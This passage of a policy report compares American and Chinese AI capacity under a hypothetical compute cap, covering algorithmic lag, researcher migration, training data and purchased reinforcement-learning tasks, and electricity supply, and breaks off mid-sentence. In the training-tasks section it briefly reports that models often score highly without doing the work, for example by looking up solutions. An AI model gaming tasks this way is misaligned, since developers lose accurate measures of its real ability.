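The lag between American and Chinese models is not enough to determine whether Chinese laboratories have improved their algorithms faster than American ones. Ho thinks the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute has changed little, so the steady lag of about seven months is consistent with algorithms improving equally fast on both sides. But if Chinese laboratories had improved their algorithms 3.5-fold a year and American ones threefold, the lag would have shrunk by only about two months after three years, which measurement error could easily hide.

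There is stronger evidence that scarcity changed the direction of research than that DeepSeek discovered more in total than it would have with ten times the chips. DeepSeek put unusual effort into saving memory and arithmetic, and its best-known techniques do both. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warns against judging the controls by a few strong models, because a shortage of chips affects a single training run less than it affects an industry's ability to experiment and serve users.

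### A leader without a cap

American laboratories faced no cap in these years, so Chinese developers could see which ideas had worked at a scale their own chips didn't allow. They could also train their models on the outputs of the American ones. Under a mutual cap, there would soon be little left to copy.

ChinaTalk considers a related case, in which American laboratories hold back each new model for an extra six months. If Chinese laboratories gain about six months by following American ones, the delay would also leave them with less new material to learn from. It might then set both sides back by about the same amount and hardly change the gap. This is a thought experiment about restraint on the American side alone, which ChinaTalk uses to argue that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

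Some Chinese executives also doubt that their companies can overtake rivals by imitating them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had warned in July 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower."

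No American frontier laboratory has had to work under a comparable shortage. If a treaty imposed one, American laboratories would start with DeepSeek's published techniques, their own unpublished ones and larger budgets for salaries. They might reduce their compute use as DeepSeek did, with more researchers working on the problem.

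## Counts of researchers: where they train, work and move

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI talent often mix up the number of technical graduates, the number of top researchers, and the number of researchers who move between the two countries. China clearly has more technical graduates. The United States had more top researchers in 2022, though its lead was shrinking. Movement is the hardest of the three to measure and may matter most under a compute cap, because researchers who move take their methods with them.

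### Graduates

ARI, an American advocacy group, wants the United States to lead in every input to AI. ARI's *The Weakest Link* cites a projection that in 2025 China would award 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and the United States about 40,000. But China has four times the population, so the United States would still award about twice as many per person. China also had 7 million software engineers in 2023, compared with 4 million in the United States.

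Few of these graduates work on AI. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website, uses profiles from OpenReview, which large AI conferences use for peer review. It lists 596 people with Chinese doctorates in its 2025 cohort, less than 1% of the 77,000. Of the people in its data who took a doctorate in China, 79% are now in the country. The Atlas leaves out engineers who never submitted a paper to one of these conferences, and a laboratory may need many such engineers.

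### Researchers near the top

The best-known count of top researchers is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) from MacroPolo, the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It places anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, in roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and anyone with a paper chosen for oral presentation there in the top 2%. These percentages come from acceptance rates, so they describe papers more than people.

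MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference and looked up all 867 authors, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The margin of error is seven percentage points. The table compares the 2022 sample with one from 2019.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
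| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working or studying at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working or studying at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The share of authors at US institutions fell even though their number rose, because the conference nearly doubled in size. Counting each person once per paper, we can estimate from the samples that there were about 3,200 authors at US institutions in 2019 and 5,200 in 2022. The number at Chinese institutions rose from about 600 to 3,500. Some of the drop in mobility may have been temporary, since China's borders did not fully reopen until 2023.

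The Economist has since repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers had begun their careers in China. It also reports a much broader count by the research company Digital Science, which finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. The two results are compatible, because China does better in less selective counts. MacroPolo notes that China's share of AI research in citation-based studies grows as the number of citations a paper needs falls.

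Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts a wider group of researchers than MacroPolo does. It uses data from the company Zeki, which has identified 658,000 people outside China with a record of contributing to AI research, data collections or new models. In 2025, 220,520 of them were in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which came second. These figures put the United States far ahead of its allies, but they can't be used to compare it with its main rival, because Zeki doesn't cover China.

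### Who stays and who leaves

One headline finding of the same Stanford report is that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. This figure is for net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so the fall could partly reflect more people leaving. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as the chart's label suggests, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. Even the 2022 gain is less than 2% of the researchers already there.

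Some of the latest drop may come from late profile updates. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Zeki keeps people at their last known location until their online profile changes, and many people don't update theirs until months after a move. Recent moves in both directions are therefore probably missing from the data.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Earlier retention was similar. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a finding that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

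With a sample of only 100, the true share that moved to Chinese institutions could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by the location of their headquarters, so they count someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. Six years may also be too short to capture many returns to China, because the *China AI Atlas* suggests that researchers who return often do so seven to ten years into their careers.

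A Hoover Institution study (2026) seems to contradict this result. It traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States went back.

The two studies selected people differently. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 100 of them go home. A study that follows all 1,000 would find that 10% return. A study of staff at a Chinese company would find that nearly everyone with American training has returned, because the other 900 don't work there. The DeepSeek figures are therefore almost no help in estimating how many researchers the United States loses.

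The career histories of DeepSeek's researchers help show whether China can staff a leading AI laboratory by itself. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose affiliations the Hoover Institution could trace, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. It could not trace another 85, so the share among all authors could be between 41% and 65%. Even at the low end, DeepSeek relies heavily on people who never trained abroad.

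Foreign experience may be more common among DeepSeek's core researchers. Thirty-one people worked on all seven papers, and only ten of them had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were also the most cited group. Most of them probably stayed in the United States only briefly. The first version of the study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of contributors with American ties had spent just one year there.

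Hoover measures researchers' quality by citations, and the median DeepSeek author's citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year. Hoover acknowledges that the rise partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's work. A high count in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek hired people who were already prominent.

### Visas, recruitment and travel limits

American policy has made life harder for Chinese researchers since 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang describe proposals to ban Chinese students, long visa delays, border searches of electronic devices, and indictments, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Most of the 100 researchers stayed anyway, so the pressure drove out few who were already established.

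It may have discouraged newcomers. The 2022 tracker found more Chinese researchers choosing to stay in China, but Chinese universities and companies were also improving quickly, and nobody has separated the two causes. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that American universities had an exceptional "capture effect" on talented Chinese students, and that shutting these students out would hurt the United States more than China. The high stay rates support the first claim, but they come from people who arrived when China had far fewer good jobs in AI, and today's students may choose differently.

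Two newer measures came too late for Stanford's data on net flow, which end in 2025, to show much of their effect. In September 2025, President Trump attached a $100,000 payment to new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. In October, China opened its K visa to young foreign graduates in science and technology, who don't need a job offer to apply. In Stanford's data, about two-thirds of the fall in net flow from its 2022 peak happened before 2025, so the H-1B payment can't explain most of it.

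China's government also recruits leading scientists individually through the Thousand Talents Program and its successors. ARI reports that it offers them signing bonuses of more than $400,000, plus housing and other benefits. According to ARI, these programs actively recruit hundreds of leading researchers a year, but it doesn't say how many work on AI. American companies have reportedly offered a few people up to $100 million.

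In 2026 China began to restrict foreign travel by staff at private AI companies. Bloomberg reported in May that the limits applied to senior AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Its anonymous sources did not know whether the rule covered every family.

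The Chinese government also introduced exit bans on 15 September for people it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Nobody has yet measured the effect of these limits. They should keep some people in China, but ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before the limits apply to them, according to Business Standard. A Chinese researcher in California might also hesitate to take a job in Beijing if it could be hard to leave again.

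### How a cap would change hiring

Large clusters have helped American laboratories recruit, because researchers want to work where they can test their ideas. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes a student who was considering Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The student had heard a rumour that staff there could not use the same cloud services as their colleagues in the United States, and said that if this was true, it made more sense to join a Chinese company.

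A cap on the size of training runs would weaken this advantage, because researchers could work on the largest permitted model in either country. But American laboratories could still let them run more experiments, since this kind of cap doesn't limit the number of chips.

A cap on each country's total stock of chips would make recruitment partly self-defeating. Suppose one country has ten units of compute, another has five, and each employs 1,000 researchers. The first country then has twice as much compute per researcher. If the second doubles its staff to compensate, the ratio becomes four to one. Each new recruit leaves slightly less compute for everyone else's experiments, so the country has to offer higher pay or some other attraction.

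Under either cap, people who know unpublished methods would become more valuable. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, hiring someone who knows methods seven and a half months ahead of a laboratory's own could, at best, help it as much as doubling its chips, and the cap would still allow the hire. One person rarely knows all of a rival's methods, so hiring a small team together would bring more. Methods that suit one laboratory's software and hardware may also take months to transfer.

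When an engineer changes employer, her old laboratory loses a worker but keeps its methods. If two laboratories each hire one engineer from the other, their head counts stay the same, but each gains knowledge of the other's methods. The net flow of researchers between two countries can therefore be zero even when there is a large exchange of ideas, and the country with the weaker algorithms gains more from that exchange.

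Even a few researchers moving may be enough to affect the competition. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers, before he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. He is one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 who left. Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

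Formal collaboration is a much narrower channel. WIRED found that 141 of 5,290 recent NeurIPS papers (about 3%) involved AI laboratories in both countries, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*. The share was about the same a year earlier. These papers also contain only what both sides are willing to publish.

If AI compute were capped, a government that believed its laboratories were ahead in algorithms would have good reason to restrict researchers from leaving. China already has rules that allow this. Such restrictions would slow the spread of methods and help the country keep its lead, but they would also make it less attractive to foreign researchers.

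A cap would also change which skills laboratories need. ARI distinguishes research scientists, who come up with new ideas, from engineers who build the software for experiments and engineers who run large groups of chips. Under a cap on chips, the engineers who run them could still add compute by reducing the time chips spend waiting for data. Raising real output from 40% to 50% of the chips' nominal speed would give a laboratory a quarter more compute from the same chips.

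AI systems make head counts even harder to compare. Some companies have told investors or the public that AI lets them do the same software work with fewer people. ARI thinks this could reduce the need for junior engineers and make rare experts more valuable, although companies might instead give junior staff other useful work. A shift in demand from junior engineers to rare experts would weaken China's advantage in numbers. But AI systems run on the capped chips, so under a tight cap a country with millions of human engineers might regain an advantage.

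### Research output per person

China leads the United States on some measures of AI output and trails it on others. Stanford HAI reports that China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%. American patents account for 52% of citations to AI patents since 2010, though inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. In 2025, American developers released 50 notable models and Chinese developers released 30.

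Dividing any of these totals by the number of researchers would not show how productive the researchers are, because American laboratories also have several times as much compute. A better model may come from better researchers, more chips or both. Under a cap, the American teams would lose some of that compute, and nobody knows how much their output would fall.

The counts also miss much of the frontier work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Leading American companies publish little about their methods, while DeepSeek describes its own in detail. An engineer who joined OpenAI and stopped publishing would disappear from MacroPolo's sample, even though rivals would most want to hire her for her unpublished knowledge. NeurIPS samples may therefore understate how many top researchers work in the United States.

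## Inventories of data: public text, private records and training tasks

A compute cap also limits how much text a developer can train on, because training on each token uses compute. The public web holds far more text than a capped training run could use, so having more of it than a rival would bring little advantage. Better text, private records and reinforcement-learning environments would matter more, and China and the United States are not equally strong in these.

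### How much text fits under a cap

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token can be written as

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to arrive at the Chinchilla rule, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20 × N, the formula becomes C = 120 × N². A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP then suits a model with about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens of text.

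Developers have since moved far from this ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising a model's training error at a fixed training budget. Developers who also care about running costs train smaller models on much more text. With 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, the same cap allows only 11 billion parameters. Generating each token with this smaller model takes about an eighth as much compute. This reduction would matter most under a cap on a country's whole stock of chips, because inference and research would have to share the same hardware.

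The table applies the formula to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratios for Llama 3 and for Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, come from Epoch AI. The last column compares the amount of text with the 400 trillion tokens that Epoch AI researchers consider usable.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Text (tokens) | Share of usable public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.5% |
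| 214 (Llama 3, 70 billion parameters) | 28 billion | 6 trillion | 1.5% |
| 554 (Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters) | 17 billion | 9.6 trillion | 2.4% |
| 1,350 (15 trillion tokens) | 11 billion | 15 trillion | 3.8% |

The figure of 400 trillion is rough. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates that web pages search engines can find held 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, but that developers could increase the effective amount up to fivefold by training on the same text several times.

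Raising the cap a hundredfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would multiply the text in every row by ten. Even the amount in the last row would then be only 38% of the usable stock. At the Chinchilla ratio, a developer would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to use the whole stock. Without a cap, developers might soon use it all. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032. A cap would remove much of the pressure to find more text.

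A compute cap would also make developers choosier about text. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets help only if the text is good. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better text improved models more than better design did. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla result, cites a finding that developers with higher-quality text should use fewer tokens per parameter. A developer with better text could therefore put more of its capped compute into a larger model.

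### Web text and private records

Chinese developers train on English text as well as Chinese. According to Epoch AI, GLM-130B, a Chinese model released in 2022, was trained on 200 billion tokens in each language. The dataset collected for Skywork-13B, released a year later, contained about 6 trillion tokens, roughly half of them Chinese. The Chinese half alone would be more than enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run at the Chinchilla ratio.

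American developers have more trouble collecting Chinese text than Chinese developers do. ARI points out that many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number linked to an identity document, while most American sites treat Chinese and domestic scrapers alike. This should help Chinese developers build models that write Chinese well and contain detailed information about China. The advantage matters less for mathematics or programming, where much of the best material is in English.

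Platforms hold far more text than search engines can reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, including text that search engines don't reach. If the world's roughly 5.5 billion internet users all wrote the same amount, China's billion users would have produced about 33–91 trillion tokens and America's 316 million about 10–29 trillion. Even the American share is several times the training data that the Chinchilla rule would allow under the cap. American platforms also collect text from users in most other countries, which ARI considers an important advantage for the United States.

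Records of people at work are scarcer and more valuable. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) for one record of a user's actions in an application. A complete record of a work task can cost about 10,000 yuan. One founder asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on model development, and the friend told him to stop making products and sell his data instead.

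Some suppliers buy the emails, chats and files of bankrupt companies and use them to recreate the companies' offices in software. One looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. Old files show what an employee did but often not why, so the supplier still has to pay experts to fill in the reasons.

American laboratories are probably better placed to get such records. Huxiu describes Anthropic sending engineers into financial companies to map their procedures and install its systems. ARI says agreements with the European Union, Britain and several Asian countries give American companies better access to foreign corporate databases, while China has only a few, less developed ones. Neither source measures how much the records improve a model.

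China has a more plausible advantage in data for robots. Robot arms learn partly from recordings of movements and forces, which are scarce on the web, and China installs about half of the world's new industrial robots. But a robot that repeats the same weld all day produces almost no new information after the first hour, so the advantage is smaller than the number of robots suggests.

Both governments also want to make official records more useful. China set up a National Data Administration in 2023 to coordinate the sharing and trading of data. ARI describes an earlier Chinese programme that gathered citizens' genetic and medical records in a national database for research. ARI thinks Chinese developers are probably already training specialised biology models on the state's databases, but it names none. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 orders agencies to digitise and standardise valuable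 federal data, and proposes secure facilities where outside researchers could train models on restricted records.

### What a training task is worth

Reinforcement-learning environments now include copies of commercial websites. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a task in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb.

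Most tasks cost $200–2,000, according to Barber and Denain. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and an accurate copy of a complex program such as Slack can cost $300,000. They quote an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task in training, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money in compute than it saves in purchase price. If 30% of a lab's tasks are useless, replacing them with sound ones raises its useful training compute by 43% without any new chips.

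Faulty tasks are common. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution, and suppliers need many rounds of corrections to prevent this. Huxiu reports that OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that it checked in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. (OpenAI had chosen ones that models often failed, so the rate across the whole set is probably lower.)

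Difficulty matters too, because methods such as GRPO need a mix of successes and failures. If a model succeeds with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 94% chance of producing a useful mix of successes and failures. If it solves the task only 2% of the time, that chance falls to 15%, and raising it to 73% takes 64 attempts, or eight times as much compute. Well-chosen tasks can therefore make up for some of the compute lost to a cap. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, and a laboratory may discard one once its model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

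Developers need tasks in many fields because skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly. An executive at Scale AI, an American data company, said that they transfer to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). More than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

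Spending on tasks is still small compared with spending on chips. Barber and Denain report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and that one projection put OpenAI's research computing in 2026 at about $19 billion. If a treaty capped the total stock of chips, laboratories could move some of their chip money into tasks. They might not be able to spend it quickly, because suppliers find it harder to check experts' work than to recruit the experts.

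### American tasks in Chinese laboratories

The best-known suppliers of training tasks are American. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write them, raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). UniPat, a Chinese supplier less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September at a $2.5 billion valuation. Huxiu estimates that the Chinese market is six months to a year behind the American one. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more from outside suppliers this year.

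Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine that sell to them, with total sales of roughly half a billion dollars. That total appears to come from a Forbes investigation. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* attributes it to industry sources, who estimated what China's six largest AI laboratories spend in a year. Some suppliers depend on these sales much more than others. China accounted for 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but reportedly for half of the $100 million annual revenue of AfterQuery, a smaller company.

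According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories often ask for the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought, because those have already proved useful. ChinaTalk argues that this saves them a lot of compute, and cites a finding that the model's attempts at tasks take up more than 70% of the time in this stage of training. But a laboratory that buys a good task still has to run its own model on it. It saves only the compute it would have spent on bad tasks, which could be much less than 70%.

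A buyer can prevent resale by paying for exclusive rights, which cost four to five times as much, or $4,000–5,000 for a $1,000 task. The extra money doesn't improve the buyer's model, so a laboratory would pay it mainly to keep its methods secret and deny the task to rivals. Under a cap, laboratories would have more reason to pay, because they could no longer get ahead by buying more chips. Rivals can still benefit a little from exclusive work, because a supplier that has made a copy of PowerPoint for an American customer will make fewer mistakes when it makes another for a Chinese customer.

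Suppliers can also lose their data to thieves. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor and that Meta suspended work with the company. A supplier that serves several leading laboratories is an attractive target because its files may show what each laboratory is trying to teach its models.

In October Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American free-market group, called for limits on selling training data to China. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) reports that the group cited Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that the sales matter. K3 is weak evidence of this. A supplier told Huxiu that Moonshot rarely buys outside data, although ChinaTalk lists Moonshot among the reported customers of the American company Surge AI. Even if Moonshot bought American tasks, K3's quality doesn't show how much they contributed.

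### Copyright and data-export law

American developers face more lawsuits over training data than Chinese ones. In 2025 ARI counted at least 47 copyright suits in the United States and about five in China. It expects Chinese courts to defer to the Communist Party if the Party decides that AI companies need the material.

So far, the American cases have mostly cost AI companies money rather than stopped them from training. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That is large for a legal settlement but only about 8% of what OpenAI is projected to spend on research computing in 2026. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so they can rule differently.

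A compute cap would make it easier to do without disputed works, since a developer would need only a few per cent of the usable public text. But a capped developer would most want quality, and books and professional journalism are among the best text available. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than collections chosen by hand, so a developer might manage without the disputed books and journalism. However, many of those web pages are also under copyright.

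China also regulates training data. Its binding rules on generative AI cover how companies handle and label that data, Poe Zhao, founder of the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express in September 2026. Regulators may inspect the data and the algorithms. The rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer that only releases a model's parameters for download may fall outside them. Chinese developers therefore face less risk from copyright holders than American developers do, but more from censors.

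The two countries also regulate data exports differently. China requires companies to get government approval before sending abroad data that affect national security, the economy, social stability or public health. American rules are narrower and mainly cover defence technology, large collections of sensitive personal data and some patent filings, according to ARI. They barely restrict the trade in training tasks, so a Chinese laboratory can buy an American lawyer's worked examples, while an American laboratory might need Beijing's permission to get similar records from a Chinese company. Washington could change its rules without a treaty, and would have more reason to do so under a cap.

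### Does China have a data advantage?

ARI lists data among the inputs in which China may be ahead, and gives five reasons.

| ARI's reason | Evidence it gives | What it could do for a model under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer legal obstacles | About 5 copyright suits, against 47 | Cheaper access to good text |
| More aggressive collection | One company's files on over 2 million people | Little, except for intelligence work |
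| One-sided access to the web | Chinese sites that shut out foreigners | Better Chinese; the extra quantity hardly matters |
| More people and more surveillance | A billion internet users, 700 million cameras | Better face recognition and similar systems |
| Stricter export rules | Prior approval for many kinds of data | Nothing directly; keeps data from rivals |

None of the five gives an example of a model that improved because of the data. The fourth relies only on the volume of data, which is less useful when large training runs are capped. The first is the most convincing, because books and journalism do improve models, but American developers have kept their lead while fighting the lawsuits.

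CSET reported an older objection from Jason Matheny, then its director, that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Footage from street cameras can train a system to recognise faces, but is of very little use for teaching a language model contract law. Stolen personal records also suit some purposes better than others. In testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) recalled the theft of American government personnel files and of Equifax's credit data on about half of all Americans, and warned that stolen data could do more harm as AI spreads. Such files could help an intelligence service choose its targets, which is a different advantage from having a better model.

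The better evidence that data improves models is about filtered text, distillation from stronger models and well-made tasks. None of these depends on a large population or many cameras. If China had a large general advantage in data, its models should also do better than its chip supply predicts. There is little sign that they do. They trail American models by about seven months, which is about the lag that a sixfold American lead in compute would produce. If the lead is larger, distillation could explain most of why the lag isn't longer.

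The trade in training tasks suggests that the United States is ahead in the kind of data that a cap on compute would make most valuable. Chinese laboratories spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on American tasks, and there is no sign that American laboratories buy Chinese ones on a comparable scale. China's export rules may be part of the reason, because they would discourage such sales even if Americans wanted to buy.

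ARI's case is stronger for specialised systems. A program that recognises faces, reads medical scans or inspects factory parts needs the right records but fairly little compute, so a limit on large training runs would not affect it. Records from China's cameras, hospitals and factories could give the country an advantage in these uses, with or without a cap.

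## Measurements of electricity: when power still matters under a cap

China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added about ten times as much generating capacity. Electricity is where China's lead is largest and easiest to measure among the inputs that a compute cap leaves unrestricted. Under most caps this lead would matter little, because both countries already have enough power for the chips they would be allowed.

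### What the two countries generate and use

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, or six weeks of that reactor's output. China used 10,400 TWh in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The United States used 4,195 TWh, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Neither country trades much electricity with its neighbours, so each generates about as much as it uses.

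China's electricity consumption grew by 5% that year, or about 495 TWh. All the world's data centres used 485 TWh, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 4,195 TWh | 10,400 TWh |
| Expected growth in 2026 | about 2% | 5.5% |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | roughly 50 GW | about 540 GW |
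| Data-centre use in 2024 | 187 TWh | 104 TWh |
| Expected increase in data-centre use by 2030 | 240 TWh | 175 TWh |

The growth rates are from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). The figure for China's new capacity is calculated from the totals in pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and the American figure comes from the US Energy Information Administration. The data-centre figures for 2024 are the IEA's national shares, 45% and 25%, multiplied by a world total of 415 TWh. The increases to 2030 are from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

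The capacity row overstates China's lead because about 80% of the capacity China added was solar and wind, which produce far less over a year than they would at full rated output.

Estimates for Chinese data centres also vary widely. ARI puts their use in 2024 at 140 TWh, a third more than the IEA does. For 2030, the IEA's figures add up to about 280 TWh, and Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives 289 TWh. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives 400 to 600 TWh. Dialogue Earth quotes a projection from a Chinese newspaper that computing will use about 6% of the country's electricity by then, which would be roughly 750 TWh. Some of these estimates probably define data centres more broadly than others. The IEA projects that American data centres will use about 430 TWh in 2030, equal to a tenth of the electricity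 the country uses today.

### Waiting for a connection

American developers mostly worry about how soon they can get power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* reports that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. Some American developers therefore plan to burn gas on site. They would have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than their data centres need, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster, because turbines are scarce.

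ARI argues that central planning lets China build power for data centres faster. This is plausible, but ARI's evidence comes from industries such as high-speed rail and solar manufacturing, and it includes no connection times. Data centres in China often depend on long transmission lines, because most of the country's renewable power is in the north and most of the demand is on the south-eastern coast. The IEA adds that senior officials have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and that developers have recently cancelled many projects.

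In Texas, politics has lengthened the wait for grid connections. By August 2026, large users had asked ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, for 474 GW, up from 63 GW in December 2024. The state's record demand is 85 GW. About 90% of the requests came from data centres, many of which will never be built. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections until state agencies had audited the projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", a study of how much power the first group of applicants could have. The order may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or sites that rely entirely on their own generators, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 21 September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits.

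Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new laws. Two weeks later the state's environmental agency began issuing permits again. One of the first went to a $24 billion gas-powered data centre that SpaceX plans to build, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* treated the whole freeze as over. But Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) says grid connections were still on hold, pending an ERCOT report due by 10 December and a regulators' meeting on 17 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January.

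Forecasts of the delays differ greatly. In August the research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Rystad Energy expects a new pause to delay only about 3 GW if it lasts until September 2027, and just over 10 GW if the pauses continue for another year. The forecasts probably differ partly because Rystad already assumes that most speculative projects won't be built. Developers have announced 300 GW nationwide between 2027 and 2030, and Rystad expects them to complete 121 GW.

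### Why developers want power now

An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, chips included, which the IEA says is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station of the same capacity. Running one kilowatt for a year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre loses its value over five years, each idle year wastes about $9,000 per kilowatt. Waiting a year for power therefore costs a developer about thirteen times as much as a year's electricity.

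As long as developers keep buying chips, each new batch needs another power connection, and whoever connects first can use its chips first. A cap on chips would end this competition for power once a country had enough for all the chips it was allowed.

In 2025 xAI's Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. That includes cooling and other equipment, and works out at

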